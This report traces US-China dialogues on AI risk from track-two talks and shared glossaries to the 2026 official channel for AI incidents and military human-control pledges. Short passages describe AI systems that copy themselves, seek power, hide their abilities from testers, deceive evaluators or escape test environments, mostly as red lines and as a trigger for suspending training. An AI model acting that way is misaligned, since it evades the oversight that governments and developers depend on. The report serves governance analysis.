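The participants agreed from the start to keep the dialogue private, and for the first few years they published nothing about it. Meserole says this rule, along with dinners and side conversations, made people more willing to talk. By the time the pandemic stopped travel, the participants already knew one another.

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other about how it understood the technology. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that the Chinese military does not know how unreliable these systems can be and will rush them into service, the planners have a reason to cut corners on safety to keep up. Evidence that Chinese experts worry about the same failures weakens that reason but does not remove it, because commanders, rather than the experts who write memos, decide when a system is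 ready.

Schneider designed scenarios to get the participants away from prepared positions. The first were simple hypotheticals, for instance about the accidental use of an AI-enabled weapon, and others dealt with AI-enabled disinformation. The Americans were unsure whether the two teams were ready to discuss nuclear use, but a hypothetical made it possible. Later the teams played full games in person, with Americans and Chinese on the same side. In these games, an AI error threatened to widen a conventional war, and Schneider wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake.

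This design leaves out what would be the hardest part of a real crisis, which is deciding whether to believe the other government's explanation. If neither team knows whose weapon malfunctioned, both can agree that the accident was unwelcome. The games may have been more informative about what each side feared. The teams took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider found that the differences between the American and Chinese choices showed where each side saw the greatest danger.

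By April 2024 the teams had agreed on some general principles. AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, in particular the rules that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. Humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government would have had much trouble accepting these principles, but the word "appropriate" leaves open how much oversight a weapon needs, which is the question on which the two militaries might differ.

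The teams also disagreed about how far AI would go. In January 2025 Hass observed that the Chinese participants tended to be more sceptical about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human abilities in all areas. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar on the Chinese team, doubted that current methods would lead to it, though Xiao said that experts in China were fiercely divided. Schneider thought the argument was partly irrelevant, because what matters for war is when leaders come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that a system is good enough to take decisions for them.

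Outsiders have little evidence for judging these dialogues because the teams do not publish records of their meetings and most descriptions come from participants or funders. Xiao said that the dialogue had achieved its original aims of understanding and trust among the experts, but conceded that political tension had limited its progress and that new sanctions made meetings harder. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Hass described rounds in which nothing seemed to move, followed by sudden advances. Both were candid, but neither specified which round produced which results. Secrecy probably helped the participants talk, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how well the talks worked.

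### Two glossaries

The teams' public product is a glossary of AI terms. Early on, they found that they lacked common definitions and often could not tell whether they disagreed or were using words differently. A terminology working group first met by video on 10 August 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the First Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). Xiao was encouraged that the five official nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

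The AI specialists worked faster because they attempted less. Each team published its own glossary, so that readers can compare the definitions. By April 2024 the Chinese had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and CISS counted 25 that had reached a "joint interpretation". Brookings said more cautiously that the teams had compared their governments' published definitions instead of seeking a shared one. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) first appeared on 30 August 2024. The Americans added nine terms in March 2025, after the Munich round where the teams exchanged definitions of AI risks, and one more in January 2026.

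Under the American entry for "meaningful human control" of a weapon, operators must make informed, conscious decisions to use it. They must also know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to be sure that the action is lawful. Finally, the designers must have tested the weapon, and the operators trained on it, well enough for the control to be effective. By this definition, a soldier who approves every target on a screen without time to examine any of them would not have meaningful control. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the working group, said that the teams discussed the phrase to find out why they understood it differently, as well as to agree on a common definition.

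The Chinese entry for "weapon" in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) divides weapons into offensive and defensive ones, a distinction the American entry does not make. The Americans define "strategic stability" as a condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. This definition covers any kind of force, so it is broader than the nuclear meaning Americans used in the earlier track 1.5 talks.

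Parallel definitions help an interpreter or an official drafting a question. They are less useful for an agreement, because two governments that sign the same sentence with different definitions in mind have agreed to different things. The American glossary also notes that none of its definitions is official.

### Whether the dialogue led to the 2024 nuclear statement

Participants describe Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement as the dialogue's greatest success. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of discussions in the dialogue laid the groundwork for the statement. Kahl more cautiously said that the teams had agreed on the principle and were proud that the two presidents had endorsed it. Forrest, whose foundation helped fund the dialogue, traced the statement to the glossary, which the teams had published less than three months earlier.

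In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials give a different account of the policy's origin. Pranay Vaddi handled arms control at the White House, and Chris McGuire suggested the policy there. An American government commission on AI recommended in 2021 that humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2021 McGuire proposed that the United States say so publicly, an idea Pentagon officials found odd. The Pentagon nevertheless promised to keep a human "in the loop" in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. Britain and France adopted versions of the promise that year, and the United States then worked for a couple of years to get a similar statement from China.

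This account is enough to explain the American half of the statement without the dialogue. The US government's position may even have influenced the dialogue. Kahl was in charge of policy at the Pentagon when it issued the review and joined the dialogue afterwards, so the American team may have been explaining a position that its government already held.

The dialogue could have mattered more in Beijing, where the idea needed supporters. McGuire says that Chinese officials are rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy, so their agreement to this sentence needs explaining. Chinese experts who had examined the principle for years could have told officials that it was safe to accept. But no Chinese official has publicly credited the dialogue, and the teams have not disclosed when they first agreed on the principle or whom the Chinese participants told. The record shows only that the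 experts reached the same conclusion at least seven months before the leaders did. Historians of the ABM Treaty still face a similar gap in the evidence after fifty years.

### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, two participants published specific proposals under their own names in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. They were Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai.

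Some of the ideas had appeared in an earlier exchange among participants. Sisson opened it, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, with a method for deciding which military AI risks to tackle first. Kahl replied with a list of measures, including a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and send orders to their nuclear forces. Sun replied that asserting "human control" was not enough, because in many systems the human merely gives formal approval. In a separate policy brief from May, Jiang had also discussed how AI adds to the entanglement of nuclear systems with space and cyber systems (Jiang, 2026).

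In September 2026, Sisson proposed that only a human should be able to initiate an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The reason is that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack.

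Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding independently to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. The proposals call for the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy, and to set up a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive software responded automatically to suspicious activity and the other mistook the response for an attack, the first government could use the hotline to explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

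The two authors hold similar positions on nuclear command systems. Both object to machines acting alone, but neither author's rule, as reported, would stop a general from ordering an AI-enabled attack on the other side's early-warning network. Kahl's pledge would have prohibited such an attack. The narrower rules are probably easier for both militaries to accept, since each may want to keep that option. However, they protect against accidents, not deliberate attacks.

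The proposals differ more in how much the two governments would have to do together. Either country could adopt Sisson's rule alone by changing its own orders. A shared definition and a hotline would both require negotiation, and a hotline also needs someone in the other capital to answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the value of the existing military line because Chinese officials refused American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The glossaries had also made limited progress. Two years after their first terms appeared, Jiang, a participant, was still calling for a shared definition of the most important phrase.

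Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Chinese officials have made similar statements, and in June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that weapons should remain under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department formally covers AI, so a Chinese participant knows which office to approach. In Washington, responsibility for AI is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, so an American participant has more people to persuade. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage.

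Later that September the two leaders agreed to set up the AI incident channel, which resembles Jiang's hotline. The paper appeared too late to have been the source of that agreement, but the idea was older. In June Xiao had called for stronger communication between the two countries about major AI incidents. Participants may have suggested the channel to officials in private, but it is also an obvious idea to anyone who knows the history of nuclear hotlines.

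### The scientists' dialogues and the Singapore Consensus

Computer scientists have their own series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which a group called the Safe AI Forum organises. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares it with Pugwash. It is not strictly a US-Chinese channel, as two of its best-known members, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, work in Canada. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, is the most prominent Chinese member. The scientists held four meetings between 2023 and 2025, which IDAIS describes as follows:

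- Oxford, October 2023: the scientists called for global action on AI safety. Yao signed.
- Beijing, March 2024: they recommended red lines for AI development. Yao and Hinton signed.
- Venice, September 2024: they called AI safety a "global public good". Yao and Hinton signed again.
- Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025: a group including Yao and Hinton warned that AI systems might pursue goals their makers did not intend.

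The Beijing meeting went furthest. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* summarises the scientists' demands as a ban on AI that copies itself without human help, seeks power, carries out cyberattacks autonomously or hides its abilities from testers. The other Chinese signatories included Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the internet company Baidu, and Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Many of the same people signed a later, much broader appeal that called for red lines without specifying them, which apparently made agreement easier to reach.

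On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Pugwash scientists worked for years to get this kind of access. But the enthusiasm did not bind anyone, and it was reported by the organisers, who had every reason to be pleased. When OpenAI's agents hacked into websites two years later, the scientists had no means of enforcing a ban.

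The complaint about engineers applies less to IDAIS than to the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, because IDAIS members understand how models work. However, many of them are university professors who do not control what the companies release. They also work more publicly than the members of CISAC did. A published statement attracts attention and signatures, but a scientist who has signed one in front of the press may find it awkward to question it at the next meeting.

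Some of the same people wrote the Singapore Consensus of 2026, which followed a scientific exchange on AI safety on 18–19 May. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists a steering committee of 14, including Bengio, Yao, Zhang, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Meserole, the American who had helped to start the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. They took part as individuals, so what they wrote does not bind their employers. The overlap helps to keep the discussions going when one forum stalls, but it also means that three or four documents calling for cooperation may represent the opinion of one fairly small group.

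### What unofficial talks leave to governments

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, convenes a track-two dialogue on the digital economy. Its participants reached a consensus in October 2025. A track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026 also included serving officials.

These meetings cannot replace talks between governments, and the people who run them rarely claim they can. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, argues in the *From Geneva* discussion that outsiders can explore ideas for officials, who have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies. Participants can be inventive because their governments can disown what they say, but this also lets officials ignore them without consequence.

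The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 show that the understanding experts build in unofficial dialogues may do little to prepare diplomats for official ones. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams had met nine times by then, and Brookings had published a list of subjects for the officials to discuss, including military uses of AI and attacks on infrastructure. Hass nevertheless calls the official meeting "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve.

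According to China Daily, Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed in October 2026 that official talks matter because they show approval from the top in Beijing, which Chinese agencies and companies need before they engage. Chinese leaders have agreed to official talks on AI under both Biden and Trump, so the unofficial AI dialogues have at least not given Beijing an excuse to avoid official talks, as the unofficial nuclear dialogues did.

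## The official AI talks, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

American and Chinese officials have held two publicly reported rounds of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Between the two rounds, the United States changed presidents, and the two governments agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. The officials who met in New York were far more senior than those in Geneva, but they had come mainly to discuss trade.

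### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi endorsed the talks at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. The American delegation had two leaders, according to Asia Society: the White House National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese foreign ministry put its Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs in charge, although its arms control department formally covers AI. The science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator had supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, which compares the two governments' accounts of the meeting.

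The two delegations issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement, and announced no project or rules. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and said keeping channels open on AI risk was part of "responsibly managing competition". They complained about China's misuse of AI without giving details, and Geopolitechs guesses they meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights.

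China described the talks as "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Its delegation objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI industry, including export controls on chips. Beijing also wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, a position the Americans did not endorse.

The Chinese had a reason to raise chip controls, though an American who had come to discuss dangerous AI systems might have thought them beside the point. Geopolitechs argues that Beijing treated the dialogue as one way to support its whole relationship with Washington, much as it had treated earlier talks on climate. The department leading the Chinese team handles that relationship, and US controls designed to keep advanced chips out of China were one of the main sources of friction.

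At Geneva, the two governments differed more in what they wanted from the meeting than in the qualifications of the people they sent. The meeting is usually summarised as American technical experts meeting Chinese diplomats, which is only roughly right. The leading Americans specialised in technology policy, but they worked for the NSC and the State Department, neither of which tests AI models. Asia Society describes the Geneva channel as the work of generalists who lacked both technical capacity and authority over frontier models. The Chinese delegation included four agencies with technical responsibilities.

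Geopolitechs reported that the two governments later agreed to hold a second round. They did not hold it under Biden, and had not formally discussed AI risks again by the time Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

### One sentence about nuclear weapons

The most concrete result of the Biden years came when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, for the last time as leaders. Washington had been pressing Beijing for months to talk about nuclear arms. The two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting also affirmed human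 control over that decision, so both governments had put it in writing.

The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI. It rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it does not cover software used to warn a president of incoming missiles. A leader with ten minutes to decide and only a computer's warning to go on would still meet the statement's requirement of human control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS has said that a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and wants the two governments to work out more detailed limits.

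AI Safety China credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the statement, but Asia Financial reported at the time that the talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions. American officials had been working on the policy since 2021 and had sought a similar promise from China for a couple of years, so Geneva probably contributed little beyond some goodwill.

Neither the Geneva channel nor the special envoy's position survived Trump's return to office in January 2025. Asia Society blames this mainly on the channel's generalist staff. The new administration's priorities seem at least as important, since a president who wanted the dialogue could have found new people to run it. According to Geopolitechs, the administration was lukewarm about safety talks, and its dealings with China on AI centred on chips.

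### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

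The AI dialogue became official four days after Trump left, when Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said, in answer to a reporter's question, that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington issued no matching statement.

American leaders confirmed the plan only in interviews. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", but that he wanted some. Bessent was more enthusiastic, counting the talks among the trip's three most important achievements and expecting them to start within four to eight weeks. They started about eighteen weeks after the summit.

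Bessent described a narrow purpose, keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, used broader language before the summit, calling for a "race to the top" on safety and for the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States alone had defined. Cai's opinion was not government policy, but it was consistent with China's insistence on the UN during the Geneva talks.

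In July the press learned that the talks were being prepared. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, according to Asia Times (2026). Trump had told Fox viewers in May that Xi was "very surprised" by how far ahead the Americans were. So people in both countries heard that their own side was negotiating from strength, which makes concessions harder to explain, though it may make talks easier to begin.

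By early September the planning was more specific. Citing people briefed on the preparations, Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. American officials had suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. They also planned to complain about distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the output of a more expensive one. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model.

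Chinese officials were eager for the talks. They repeatedly told the Americans how important the dialogue was and saw it as a major outcome of the coming summit. They also questioned whether the United States was adequately regulating its most advanced models.

Chen reports that, as part of these preparations, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals. This is better evidence of influence than exists for most of the unofficial dialogues, but Mundie was conveying Washington's ideas, and it does not show that his group originated any of them.

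Chen's sources expected a meeting devoted entirely to AI. They thought Kratsios and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, might attend. A US Treasury spokesperson said only that the two sides "may meet in October".

The 20 September meeting in New York was a trade meeting with AI on the agenda. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one, which included Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is almost entirely about trade despite its title. It ends with one sentence on AI, which gives no details, and it does not mention Kratsios or Yin. Berkowitz adds that Bessent spent the weekend working on a channel for AI incidents, so the AI part of the meeting had at least one practical aim.

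The new arrangement had far more authority behind it than the Geneva talks. He Lifeng belongs to the Politburo, the roughly two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party, and Trump had authorized Bessent to run the trade negotiations that led to the AI dialogue. An agreement between the two could go straight to their presidents. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could now interrupt the AI talks too, as a quarrel over Taiwan had interrupted the nuclear ones.

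### The Washington summit and its two texts

Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September for a three-day visit. Trump had said beforehand that superintelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He had some grounds for his claim about China. At a G20 meeting a few weeks earlier, China had signed an American-backed text that discouraged new rules for AI. Chinese state-backed media had also attacked the American company heads calling for slower development.

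In the talks on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that humans must keep it under control. He also urged the two countries to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Trump publicly rejected this idea two days later. He told reporters that the United States led by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

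The two governments published separate lists of results. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's visit late on 25 September, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints its main points. Xinhua published the Chinese list on 26 September in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both lists.

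| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders "agreed to use the term 'super intelligence'" | "AI" throughout; no agreement on a name |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
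| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Apart from the name, the passages are nearly identical, which suggests that officials negotiated them together. Other parts of the lists also match closely. Both include the same phrase about tolls on international waterways and the same reference to the two countries having been allies in the Second World War. Both also include a promise of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", whereas the American fact sheet in May included only fairness and reciprocity. Because the lists otherwise match so closely, the remaining differences on AI look deliberate.

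The most obvious disagreement is over the name. The Chinese government's own list does not show that Xi agreed to say "super intelligence", and Chinese accounts of later meetings still refer to AI. Trump made the term official in the United States on 29 September with an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He prefers the new name because "artificial" suggests to him that the technology is fake.

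The difference between the American term, "superintelligence" (SI), and the Chinese term, "AI", could matter if somebody has to use the incident channel. Many specialists use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any human. The American list applies the term to "the applicable emerging technologies" without naming them. If a fairly simple program that nobody would call superintelligent started disrupting hospital computers in both countries, it would qualify as an AI incident under the Chinese text. It would probably also qualify as an SI incident, because Washington uses the two terms for the same thing. Officials would be wise to agree on what the terms cover before the first call.

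The two texts also differ on timing. A meeting in October, the month the Treasury had mentioned, would have satisfied the American "by November" but not the Chinese "in November". Beijing's wording would put the session in the same month as Trump's visit to Shenzhen, where China, as host, could present it as a result of the visit. Both texts use the word "next", which implies that both governments counted the conversation in New York as the first exchange.

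Both lists commit the governments to exchange views but not to agree on anything. Each government promised to establish the incident channel but gave no date, and neither list describes how it might work. The Chinese list also records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but that item does not mention AI.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump's meeting with Xi the following week was to advance this work. On 16 November, before the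 meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The written record of what they said about AI is short. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times and to Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). Both took this from Chinese state media, so it is China's account of its own leader's remarks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The plan may eventually cover AI, but the announcement concerns the relationship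 as a whole.

Everything about military decisions comes from Bessent, who described the understanding on CNBC the next day. He put it in three ways, which Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, and The Straits Times quote:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

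These are different rules. A drone that finds and attacks a single truck without human approval would break the first rule but probably not the other two, because attacking one truck is not a major operation. The third rule concerns only the launch, so a general could order an offensive and let software choose every target afterwards. Bessent was speaking on live television and may not have intended any of these distinctions, but two governments that meant to keep such a promise would have to choose one version.

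He also said "involved", a weaker word than "control" in the 2024 statement. But the Shenzhen understanding would cover conventional war, which the promise about nuclear weapons did not.

China has not confirmed this unwritten understanding in any of its published accounts of the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. The Lima statement was narrower, but the evidence for it is much better because both governments put it in writing. Meanwhile, the US military is building up its autonomous forces. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

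At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails". Frudd reports that he also said there that "whoever wins SI wins". Trump told a Fox News correspondent that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, though not if this would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". These statements went further than his comments in May, when he had said that competitors could not easily agree on guardrails, but he named no rule that the two countries had accepted.

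It is doubtful that the dialogue held the session that both governments had promised for November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting, its participants or its results. They may have counted the presidents' conversation as the promised session, although it is unlikely to have covered the testing methods that Bessent had promised, which are work for specialists. Officials may also have met privately, or the session may have been delayed, as the first one was over the summer.

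The two leaders are next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, which both intend to attend. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. No date for another session of the AI dialogue has been made public.

### Who can test, decide and negotiate

If the two governments wanted to promise that any AI model with strong hacking skills would be tested before its release, someone in each would have to design and run the tests, decide what result is too dangerous, have the power to hold a model back, and settle the terms with the other country. Asia Society, writing between the May and September summits, found that no agency in either capital can do all of this.

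| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test models | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation; the Energy Department and its national laboratories, for nuclear and radiological risks | Several laboratories and institutes, many of them members of the China AI Safety and Development Association |
| Decide policy | The White House, with the National Security Agency, the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department among those seeking influence | The party leadership, with the internet regulator, the planning commission, the industry ministry and the security ministries |
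| Negotiate | The Treasury, with the State Department | Vice-Premier He Lifeng's trade team, with the foreign ministry |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department. It has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily allow it to evaluate their advanced models. CAISI can advise a company against releasing a model but cannot block the release.

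CAISI's position in Washington isn't secure either. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for now. CAISI would also be an awkward partner for Beijing, because its tasks include assessing Chinese models, and those assessments can become political.

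The American security agencies have more power but less experience testing AI. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process to evaluate the hacking abilities of new models. It encourages companies to give the government access up to 30 days before release, though this is again voluntary. The order makes the benchmark secret because publishing it could reveal something about American cyber operations. An American negotiator could therefore hardly tell a Chinese counterpart where the United States sets the threshold, which is the first thing the counterpart would want to know.

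The Treasury handles the negotiations because the dialogue came out of the trade talks. It has influence with the president, but AI has never been one of its main subjects, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to be stretched. The State Department's bureau for arms control and strategic stability would be the natural choice for talks on military AI, but a less obvious one for talks on commercial models.

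The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions. Its founders presented it around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, with the backing of Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua University. Unlike CAISI, it does not test models itself, though some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would complicate any cooperation with a US agency.

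The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can keep generative AI services off the market, because companies must register them and pass security assessments before offering them to the public. But the regulator is mainly concerned with online content, public opinion and data, and no Chinese agency has a clear mandate to judge whether a frontier model could help with a cyberattack or escape control. In the United States, CAISI knows how to look for such dangers, but no agency has clear authority to hold a model back because of what CAISI finds.

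The Chinese foreign ministry can speak about AI abroad but lacks the rank to give orders to the planning commission, the security ministries or the military. He Lifeng has that rank, and his network has influence inside the planning commission, but another vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, is responsible for technology policy. Chen's sources had mentioned Ding as an alternative leader for the talks. Asia Society thinks this division is intentional, because Xi balances his senior officials against one another and has put none of them in charge of all AI policy. A Chinese negotiator may therefore have to consult several powerful people before accepting even a technical proposal.

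These arrangements have already hindered contact between specialists. American officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even when both attended the same international meetings. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it. Many people in Washington hear this as a request for American technology.

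Asia Society's explanation has limits. The statement on nuclear weapons required no testing agency, and the two presidents agreed to it in 2024 even though their bureaucracies were no better organised then. The failure to hold a second round after Geneva also had political causes that better-organised bureaucracies would not have removed. Bureaucracy becomes the main obstacle only when the governments want to do something technical together. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is the first item of that kind on the official agenda, and he will need CAISI, or someone with its skills, to carry it out. Beijing will have to decide which of its laboratories should take part and what they may share.

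## What an agreement could contain and how it could be checked

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent wants is one of the least demanding things the United States and China could do together on AI. Other proposals range from a shared set of terms to a treaty that would stop both countries from training more powerful models.

### Common ground in policy documents

A government is more likely to keep a promise that matches what it already wants at home. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for such matches in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. These included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. The study left out international declarations to focus on what each country says to its own people.

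Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or type of regulation they discussed. Two of them separately judged whether the overlap on each topic was strong, moderate or weak, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They found strong overlap on two risks, unreliable systems and users who know too little about the systems they use. They also found strong overlap on two approaches, using AI to improve safety and consulting people outside government. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, testing and outside audits. It was weak on privacy, legal liability and controls on the inputs to AI, such as computing power.

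The documents overlapped most on reliability, where agreement is easiest because almost every government wants reliable software. The weak overlap on computing power matters more, because the most detailed plans for limiting AI depend on controlling chips.

Chinese and American documents also used similar words for different concerns. In 2024, a Chinese standards committee listed AI's possible use in making chemical or biological weapons as a risk, but a later draft left it out. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but classed the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The American documents focused on how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. A model that refuses to name a banned chemical would do well on the Chinese test, yet it might still help a chemist make one.

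Parts of the study are out of date. Its American half relies heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. On the Chinese side, the standards committee's latest safety framework mentions models that deceive their testers, escape test environments or improve themselves, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The study therefore probably understates how much Chinese officials now worry about loss of control, although the framework is guidance and does not bind companies. Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that the topics two countries agree on are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

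### Shared terms and shared methods

In late September 2026, days after the Washington summit, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, proposed a common language for AI risks. Liu wants the two countries to agree on how much independent action makes an AI system dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. 최 reports the proposal in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, drawing on the South China Morning Post.

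Liu is wary of the fixed red lines that Jiang and the IDAIS scientists favour, because the technology changes too fast for anyone to say exactly where danger begins. He would scale the response to the risk. For example, an agent that copied itself to another machine inside a test might require only a report, while the developer of one that copied itself onto the open internet might have to suspend training.

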